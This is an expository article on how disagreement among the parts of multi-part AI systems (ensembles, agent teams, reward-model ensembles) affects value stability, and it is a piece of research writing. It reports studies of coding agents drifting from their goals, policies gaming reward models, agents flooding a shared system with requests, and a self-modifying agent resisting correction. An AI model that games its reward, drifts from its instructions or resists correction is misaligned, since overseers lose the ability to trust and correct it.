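# Internal disagreement and the stability of values in AI systems made of several parts

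## What value stability means and how a system comes to have disagreeing parts

Many AI systems are made of several parts that would sometimes choose differently if each acted alone. For example, a bank may average the outputs of ten fraud detectors, and a software firm may have one language model write code and another review it. A part with goals of its own is called a subagent. A system's values are stable to the extent that the whole system keeps pursuing the same things from one run to the next, over time, under optimisation pressure, and when it can change itself. Disagreement among the parts can make the system's values more or less stable.

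Suppose three language-model agents review a plan to move a company's customer records to a new server overnight. Two approve, and the third objects that nobody has tested the backup. If the backup is broken, the objection saves the records, and a company that had relied on just one of the three, picked at random, would have had a two-in-three chance of losing them. But if the backup is fine, and the third agent objects because it has instructions to look for faults and always finds one, the records stay on an old server with known security holes. The agent objects again the next night, and after two weeks the team has in effect adopted a policy of never moving anything, which nobody asked for. Whether the disagreement helps depends partly on why the agent objects and partly on the procedure that turns three opinions into one action.

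### Four tests of value stability

- Repetition: the system makes the same choice when it meets the same question again. A medical model that recommends surgery from a set of notes on Monday recommends it from the same notes on Tuesday.
- Duration: the system keeps its goal through a long task. A coding agent with orders to write fast code is still writing fast code at the fortieth file.
- Optimisation pressure: the system pursues the same thing when training or search pushes hard on the score that stands in for it. A model rewarded for helpfulness goes on becoming more helpful, and not just wordier, as its score climbs.
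- Self-modification: the system keeps its goal when it can rewrite its own code or build a successor. A chess program that could edit its definition of winning leaves the definition alone.

Language models can answer consistently when asked the same question repeatedly, even where people are divided. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each, at a setting that lets answers vary. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy of the decisions was zero, so each gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half the cases. The 25 physicians who answered the same cases split far more, and on 24 of the 50, no more than 70% of them chose the same option.

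A model can behave the same way across repeated runs and still change over the course of a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective as a task goes on. The change need not be deliberate. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve requests in a row under a standing order to put speed before security, and planted comments in the code that favored security. None of GPT-5 mini's ten runs broke the order at the start, but all ten did by the ninth request. Because the runs agreed with one another at both points, comparing them at only one point would not have revealed the change. One part of a system can also pick up drift from another. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that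 several agents that held a goal for 30 steps alone lost it when they continued a run in which a weaker model had already drifted.

Optimisation pressure matters because developers usually train on a proxy for what they want, often a reward model, which learns to score answers as people would. Overoptimisation is pushing the proxy so high that the thing it stood for gets worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model can produce three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare bad answer scores highest. A single draw has an expected quality of about 0.74. Drawing four answers and keeping the one with the best score raises that to 0.84, because the four usually include only the two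 common answers, which the proxy ranks correctly. Drawing a hundred lowers it to 0.47, because the bad answer is then very likely to be among them.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between proxy and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Whether a flawed proxy behaves this way depends on whether its errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. A reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that using it to choose the best of many answers does no harm.

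For self-modification the standard tool is the utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility weighs those numbers by their probabilities and takes the action with the highest total. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future:

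- A "hedonistic" agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then. It makes the replacement, since every future then scores the maximum.
- An "ignorant" agent does not take into account that a modification will alter its later behaviour. It is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent foresees the effect and judges it by its present utility function. It sees that its altered self would play worse chess, and declines.

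Everitt and colleagues proved that if the realistic agent's starting policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof assumes a perfect optimiser. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops that assumption and concludes that an agent that sometimes picks suboptimal actions can lose its alignment exponentially through self-modification, whereas one that only has inaccurate knowledge does not. Even a perfect optimiser may have reason to change its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that an agent would do so if others could observe the change and would, in return, treat it well enough by the standard of the old goal.

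An agent can approve of building copies of itself and still fail this test. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that is content with any result that is good enough. It approves of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser, because the maximiser's results would be good enough too. Its successor would then no longer think as it did.

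### Three kinds of disagreement

If the company asks the objecting reviewer about the plan four more times and gets approval each time, the objection was probably random error. Such error can be large. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict emojis for tweets, five times per tweet, at a setting meant to keep randomness low. More than half of the tweets got inconsistent answers, although both models were consistent on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues do not call this pure noise, because the answers cluster around a preferred response instead of scattering evenly.

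An objection that recurs when the review is repeated may come from a different belief about the facts. For example, one reviewer may think the last backup is three weeks old, while the others think it was made last night. Once someone checks the log, reviewers with the same aims should agree.

The remaining possibility is that the reviewers differ in values. All three may put the chance of losing the records at 1%, but one may still hold that no gain in speed is worth that risk, and they could not resolve this disagreement by checking the logs.

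Telling the last two apart is hard. Chandak and colleagues gave every model identical case notes and asked repeatedly, which removes most of the random error. They then inferred from each model's choices how much weight it put on four principles of medical ethics. Four models gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with about 44% for the physicians as a group. The gap may reflect different values, but two models with the same values could also differ this way if they disagreed about a patient's odds of survival. The inferred rankings are also fragile. When other physicians relabelled the options according to the principles they served, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models.

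### Four architectures and their parts

In an ensemble, engineers train several models for the same job and combine their outputs. Each part is a complete model. The models differ because each started from different random weights or was trained on a different sample of the data, so their disagreements mostly come from errors or differing beliefs, and seldom from differing values. The known weakness of ensembles is correlated error, where several models make the same mistake on the same input. The ensemble is then wrong even though its parts agree.

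The society of mind is Marvin Minsky's theory of human thought, set out in his 1986 book of that name. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert built at MIT to copy children's block towers. No single method of seeing worked well alone, and they concluded that intelligence must come from many specialised processes working together. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part of the mind that is simple enough to understand, and an agency as an assembly of parts considered by what it can accomplish as a unit. Either can be a part in the sense used here. Minsky's agents are on the scale of a subroutine, far simpler than today's language-model agents. But different agents can have quite different purposes, so conflicts that resemble value disagreement are part of the design.

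In a mixture of experts, a router inside a neural network sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the network combines their outputs. Each expert is a part. This case fits the definition only loosely, because an expert produces no action, only numbers that later layers process, and training adjusts all the experts towards one objective. An expert "would choose differently" only in the sense that the network's answer would change if the router sent everything to that expert. Theories differ on whether anything inside a single trained network should be called a subagent.

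In an agent team, several language-model agents with separate contexts and roles work on one task, often under a coordinating agent. Each part is a model together with its instructions and everything it has read so far, so two parts can have the same weights and still disagree. Roles often cause trouble. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes verifiers that pursue their role's objective instead of the shared one, and so reject results that already satisfy the task.

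### From several preferences to one action

A part with a utility function can compare any two options. Preferences can also be incomplete, leaving some pairs unranked without treating them as equally good. Suppose a reviewer prefers neither a fast, risky move nor a slow, safe one. If it considers the two equally good, saving an hour on the fast move would make it prefer that move. If its preferences are incomplete, it would prefer the improved fast move to the old one but still not rank it against the slow one. Groups can easily end up with incomplete preferences, even when each member has a definite ranking. If a team counts one plan as better than another only when every member does, any pair on which the members disagree stays unranked.

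An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the outputs or preferences of several parts into one action. Suppose postponing the server move has utility 0 for all three reviewers, while going ahead has utility 2 and 1 for the two who approve and −6 for the objector. Under majority vote, the move goes ahead. Under a rule that adds the utilities, the total is −3, so the move is postponed. It is also postponed if any member can veto it. If the objector's utility is −2 instead, the total is +1, and the move is postponed only under the veto rule. In both cases two reviewers approve and one objects, but the outcome depends on the rule used to combine their preferences.

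Adding up the parts' utilities raises another problem, because a utility function has no natural unit. If all the objector's utilities were multiplied by ten, it would still make the same choices when acting alone, but the total would change. Someone has to choose a common scale, and that choice determines how much each part counts.

### Checks on one another, or a tug of war

Some people expect disagreement to make a system more stable, because a plan that exploits a flaw in one part's judgement must still get past parts without the flaw. Minsky made such checks a large part of his account of the mind. Singh describes Minsky's "censors", agents that suppress the thinking that precedes a dangerous action, and his "B-brains", which watch other parts of the mind for faults such as going round in circles. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post from the MATS research programme, applies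 this idea to values and suggests that somewhat inconsistent preferences may protect an agent from internal reward hacking, or gaming its own standard of success.

The same post can also be used to support the opposite view, because it describes preferences as subagents struggling for power. A comment on it gives the example of someone waking with a hangover. The subagent that wants to be productive has a reason to suppress the one that wants to drink, which cares too little about the future to fight back. In theory the subagent with the long-term goal should end up in control, but many people keep drinking for years.

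In *3.1 Conflict*, a section of his book, Minsky gives the example of a child playing with blocks. The agent Builder tries to make a tower taller while the agent Wrecker tries to knock it down, and both work under a higher-level agent, Play-with-Blocks. A long conflict between them weakens Play-with-Blocks against rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, it also weakens Play, one level higher, and Eat or Sleep may then take over. The child's goal changes even though no agent was trying to end the game.

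Minsky's principle of non-compromise, in the wording that Nygren reproduces in *Glossary of Terms*, holds that an agent loses standing among its competitors the longer its subordinates stay in conflict. Singh presents the principle as a method in which a manager responds to disagreement by bringing in a third agent with another perspective, instead of averaging the two it has. Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, applies it to comparing quantities. An administrator for appearance reports "more" when the agent Tall is active and "less" when Thin is active. When both are active it reports nothing, which leaves the question to other agents. On this account, conflict does damage when it lasts, and a system that can refer disputes to other agents could benefit from a disagreement that would wreck a system that can't. This is little more than a hypothesis, since Singh notes that few people have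 tried to implement much of the theory.

### Stable values and good values

A system can pass all four tests and still pursue a terrible goal. Yudkowsky's example is an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips, which is reflectively stable because it will build only successors with the same goal. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. If its designers specified the utility function wrongly and want to correct it, the agent will resist. Menon and colleagues similarly worry that language-model agents that hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct.

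Consistency can also mislead an observer. On the emoji task, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's accuracy from its consistency, the rate at which it repeated its most frequent answer. The gap was 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o, so a repeated answer was poor evidence of a correct one. The stakes are higher in medicine. Chandak and colleagues warn that one consistent model in wide use would apply the same priorities to every patient, whereas patients now see doctors whose priorities differ. They consider using a jury of models with different values, but note that choosing the models, their number and the weight of each vote is itself a value judgment.

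## Averaging the parts: which errors cancel and which remain

The simplest way to combine several outputs into one is to average them. This works whenever the outputs are numbers, such as scores, forecasts or the probabilities that models assign to possible answers, and it is the usual method for ensembles. Averaging removes errors that differ between parts but keeps errors that the parts share.

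### Bias and variance

Suppose a model estimates how long a backup will take to restore, and the true time is 60 minutes. Over many runs it answers 40, 50 and 60 equally often. Its average answer is 50, so it has a bias of ten minutes. The variance of its answers, which is their mean squared distance from 50, is about 67. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or about 100 + 67 = 167.

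A company that averaged a hundred runs would get an estimate very close to 50 every time. The error would fall from 167 to about 100, but the estimate would still be consistently about ten minutes too low.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this split to study how AI systems fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while one that does something different each time has high variance. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0.4 for the backup model. It ranges from 0, when a system makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its average behaviour is correct and all its error is scatter. Averaging repeated runs can remove at most this share of the error.

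### How models fail on longer and harder tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question and compared them with a fixed target, which was the correct option, a pass on every software test, or the answer a safe model should give.

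For every task and every frontier model in the study, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned or acted for longer. Difficulty could explain much of this pattern, since models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues split the responses to each question at the median length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but much less consistent in its errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern may come from the questions and not from the models, because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one. This explanation fits the multiple-choice results better than the coding results, where runs with more actions on the same task were also less consistent.

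The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions it tended to rise with size, although this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in both cases, but on the hard questions their bias shrank faster than their variance. Bias also shrank faster than variance with size when Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the minimum of a function. The study also includes an older survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but only 11 people did the ranking.

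In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. RobertM also points out that the measure is variance's share of the error, so a model with almost no error can still score close to 1. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, and RobertM sees no reason to find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that if such a model pursued a wrong goal, the goal would at least vary between copies and over time, unless training had aimed at it directly. After this exchange, Hägele and colleagues revised their online summary, where they call the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. That description fits the data, and the finding about length has much more support.

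Hägele and colleagues also tested averaging directly by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias did not change. Error-incoherence also fell, because bias made up a growing share of the remaining error.

Averaging has the most scatter to remove on long tasks, but it is also hardest to use there. A company can average 32 estimates of how long a restore will take, but it can't have an agent delete the old server 32 times and average the results. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about actions in the world, which usually can't be undone.

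### The variance of an average

Variance fell so neatly in that experiment because the samples for each question were independent draws from one model, and variance was measured around that model's own average answer. The members of an ensemble are different models, and their errors tend to be correlated across questions.

Suppose each of n members makes an error with variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the sum has two sources. Each member contributes its own variance, which gives ns² in total. Each ordered pair of members contributes a covariance of rs², and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

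variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If five members each have an error variance of s² = 1 and their errors are independent (r = 0), the error variance of their average is 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, it is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below 0.6 at that correlation.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
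|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that this floor is a classical result in both portfolio theory and ensemble theory. Owning shares in many companies protects an investor from the failure of one company but not from a fall in the whole market. By the same formula, an ensemble of n members with correlation r is equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent members. Five members with r = 0.6 are equivalent to about one and a half. Even a small correlation greatly reduces the benefit of a large group. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at r = 0.1 a committee of a thousand does no better than about ten independent voters.

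The analysis so far covers variance but not bias. If each of the five members underestimates the restore time by ten minutes on average, their average does too, whatever r is. Biases in opposite directions do cancel, so combining members that overestimate with members that underestimate can give a more accurate result than either group alone. But members that learned from the same data, or from the same flawed objective, are likely to be biased in the same direction.

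Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the designers wanted. They expect the first gap to shrink along with the variance as models become more capable, so the second would come to dominate where designers specify the objective badly. Averaging several models trained on such an objective would not reduce the second gap. The ensemble would do better on the repetition test of value stability because it would make the same choice more often, but that choice would be no closer to what the designers wanted. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness when their members share a flaw.

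### How correlated real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards, as did models with the same architecture on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. If that trend continues, ensembles of better models will be more accurate, but their members' errors will be less independent.

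Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models with nothing in common will tend to choose it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. The cause of the agreement makes little difference to a group decision. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

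Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the lost independence. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could never raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. Human annotators also shared errors, but less, and the figures corresponding to the models' 2.2 were between 4.0 and 5.8 on Kohli's three datasets.

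A majority vote can still be reliable when the voters' errors are correlated. Suppose several models are each right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 60% of the time on tricky ones. Their errors are correlated because they all do worse on the same questions, yet a large enough majority will be right on both kinds. If their accuracy on tricky questions drops to 40%, a large majority will be wrong on nearly all of them. *Odds Law* proves the general result for yes-or-no votes. Shared influences only increase the number of votes needed to reach a given accuracy, unless they push the members' accuracy below one half in some situations. In those situations, extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong.

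A mean correlation can also hide how often every member fails at once. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), so no vote or router that picks one of the models' answers could succeed on those problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted a rate of only 2.3%. With just 17 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

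The best case for combining different models comes from problems with many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took 12 candidate solutions to each problem from one model. The study then chose among them using either that model's most common answer or the most common answer among models from different families that had each solved the problem separately. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the mixed panel got 17 right and the single model 11. On GPQA science questions, the panel led by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance.

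Liu's explanation is that wrong answers in competition mathematics are spread over many numbers, while the right answer collects votes. The whole panel never agreed on the same wrong answer in the 2024 competition or its 2025 successor, but it did on 4% of problems in a collection of olympiad mathematics, 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions. Each MMLU-Pro question has a fixed list of options, and wrong answers often coincide. Many decisions about values also have a fixed and often short list of options. If the only options are to approve or reject a plan, all the parts that choose wrongly give the same wrong answer.

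A simple check can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The more consistent the models are, the more of their shared errors are of this kind.

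### Copies of one model

Agent teams often consist of copies of one model, which makes independence even harder to achieve. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents wrote stories without guidance on the subject, and several in different runs titled their first submission "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

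Agents' tendency to make the same choice does more harm when they share a resource than when two of them pick the same branch name. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and with no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

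These examples come from agents with nearly identical instructions and histories. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. Adding copies to a team therefore adds labour but few new opinions on questions where the underlying model has a strong tendency.

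### Diversity and its cost

Developers can try to lower the correlation by training the members to differ, but members can also differ by being wrong. If all five members of an ensemble answer a question correctly and confidently, any pressure to disagree pushes at least one of them away from the right answer. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) studied image classifiers and found that rewarding diversity during training changed all predictions, including the correct ones. Ensembles of large networks did worse because most of their predictions were already confident and correct, while ensembles of small networks, which make more mistakes, had more to gain. Language models may behave differently, but the logic suggests that forcing diversity does more harm as the members improve.

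An easier method is to give copies of one model different instructions. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and, in some attempts, instructed the model to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. The standard prompt averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts scored 40, 40 and 38, well within the normal variation between runs. The three alternative prompts scored 37, 39 and 36 when each was used for all eight attempts, so the new strategies were probably somewhat weaker and brought no visible gain.

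Nitarach concludes from 19 estimates, all negative, that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated. The estimates are not evidence of this, because the formula behind them always gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem on which some of N attempts succeed and some fail, regardless of what the model did. The formula also leaves out problems on which every attempt failed, where a shared error would show.

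Choosing members that already differ avoids retraining, but mixing models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that label claims true or false based on a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

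Their formula explains why. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that shared rate to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than a sizeable gain in independence, and a reviewer chosen for being different may not be worth using if it is also less accurate.

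Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success with a less obvious criterion, how well two models' answers compress together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and corrected for the answers' length and the characters they contain. Answers that share little structure compress poorly as a pair. Models whose answers shared less structure also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared errors once they held this structural difference fixed.

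Under majority vote, groups of five models picked by the structural measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than random groups of equal ability, but most of the shared error remained. The models also answered separately, whereas a team whose members talk before answering can lose some of its initial independence.

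## Treating disagreement as a warning: penalties, and stopping to ask

An average discards how far the parts disagreed. Suppose five reward models all give one answer a score of 6, and give another answer scores of 2, 2, 6, 10 and 10. Both answers average 6, but at least two of the models must be badly wrong about the second. A system can use this disagreement by lowering the scores of answers its parts disagree on, or by stopping to ask a person.

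### How training exploits a reward model

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model (the policy) writes answers, and training adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The standard algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

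Suppose a reward model was trained on comparisons in which people slightly preferred answers with bulleted lists, and it now adds two points for any list. At first the policy writes few lists, so the error does little harm. But lists score well, so training makes them more common, and soon the policy uses them where a sentence would do. The reward model was trained on few such answers, so it is likely to make new errors on them, and training then reinforces whichever of those errors raise the score. None of this requires intent, because it follows from selecting answers by a score that contains errors.

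### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

If reward models make different errors, an answer that exploits one of them should look worse to the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, or "worst-case optimisation";
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, or "uncertainty-weighted optimisation", where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

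The table applies the rules to three answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 10.24 | 2.28 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If only A and B are available, the mean picks A. The minimum picks B, and so does the variance penalty for any λ above about 0.14. Whether B is the better choice depends on why one model scored A so low. The cautious rules avoid a bad answer if that model alone detected that A cites a study that doesn't exist, but they reject a good one if the model just penalizes semicolons for no good reason. The minimum is the more extreme of the two cautious rules because it uses only the lowest score.

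Suppose C also cites an invented study, but in a confident academic tone that all five models learned to reward. Its true quality is 2. All three rules pick C over both alternatives, and the variance penalty deducts nothing because the models all give C the same score.

The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, so only the difference between two scores matters in training. A model could therefore score every answer to a question ten points lower without losing accuracy. Its score would then always be the minimum, and the other models' scores would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls each pair's scores towards zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, since a constant offset doesn't change how it ranks the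 answers.

### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues needed a standard of true quality to measure overoptimisation, so they followed Gao and colleagues in using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. This model, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers, and five much smaller reward models learned from the labels. The five trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In half of the comparison, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree about that often.

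In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, using the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, so the gold score eventually fell as n increased. It did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty.

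Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's behaviour moves away from that of the model it started as. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that performance suffered significantly.

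Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with their source. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences.

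The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models disagreed about the answers that optimisation selected. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so fine-tuning with a new seed had created little diversity.

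The ensembles reflected this on Reddit summaries, where best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds raised that to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Both ensemble figures come from taking the mean of the models' scores, which was usually the best rule or close to it. The choice of rule made little difference, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the others.

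In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues found five failures that even the ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent:

- In the dialogue task, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%. It was about 8% in the human preference data, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied about twice as much text from the post.
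- Summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, which would have given them more to get wrong.

The ensemble members agreed that each of these changes was an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data, but underestimate it far from that data. Optimisation moves the policy into those distant regions, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

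The source of the errors probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Randomly flipped labels favour no particular style of answer, whereas human comparisons contain real tendencies, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, which every member can learn and exaggerate. The choice of judge also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a general language model that had not seen those preferences, and the language model's scores revealed more reward hacking.

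More recently, Fu and Xue (2026) tried to get the benefit of an ensemble without running several models. In *UMM-RM*, they turn one reward model into a mixture of eight experts, train it on preferences and then average the experts' parameters into a single network. In PPO training with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged versions that had used four or six specialised experts per token generally kept higher gold scores than four-member ensembles under any of the three rules. The merged models' gold scores still fell after a peak, and the gold model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of their flaws. Merging also leaves only one score per answer, so nobody can use disagreement between the experts as a warning.

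### Errors that disagreement cannot show

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of why penalties for disagreement miss some failures. In its simplest version, each reward model's error has a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. The two are independent, and the models' own parts are independent of one another and have equal variance. For J models,

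variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] × Var(u)

where disagreement is the variance of the J scores for one answer. The first line is the correlation formula from the previous section in another form. The second line does not contain c at all, so disagreement reflects only the errors that averaging already reduces.

Suppose five models have no shared error and Var(u) = 4. Their expected disagreement is 3.2, and the variance of their mean's error is 0.8. If all the error is shared instead, with Var(c) = 4, the disagreement is zero and the variance of the mean's error is 4. A warning based on disagreement would go off for the more accurate ensemble but not for the less accurate one.

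No statistic computed only from the models' scores can fix this. Five scores of 8 could mean that the answer deserves an 8, or that it deserves a 2 and all five models overrate it by 6. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores cannot distinguish these cases without outside evidence, such as a human check or a problem with a known solution, or further assumptions about the errors.

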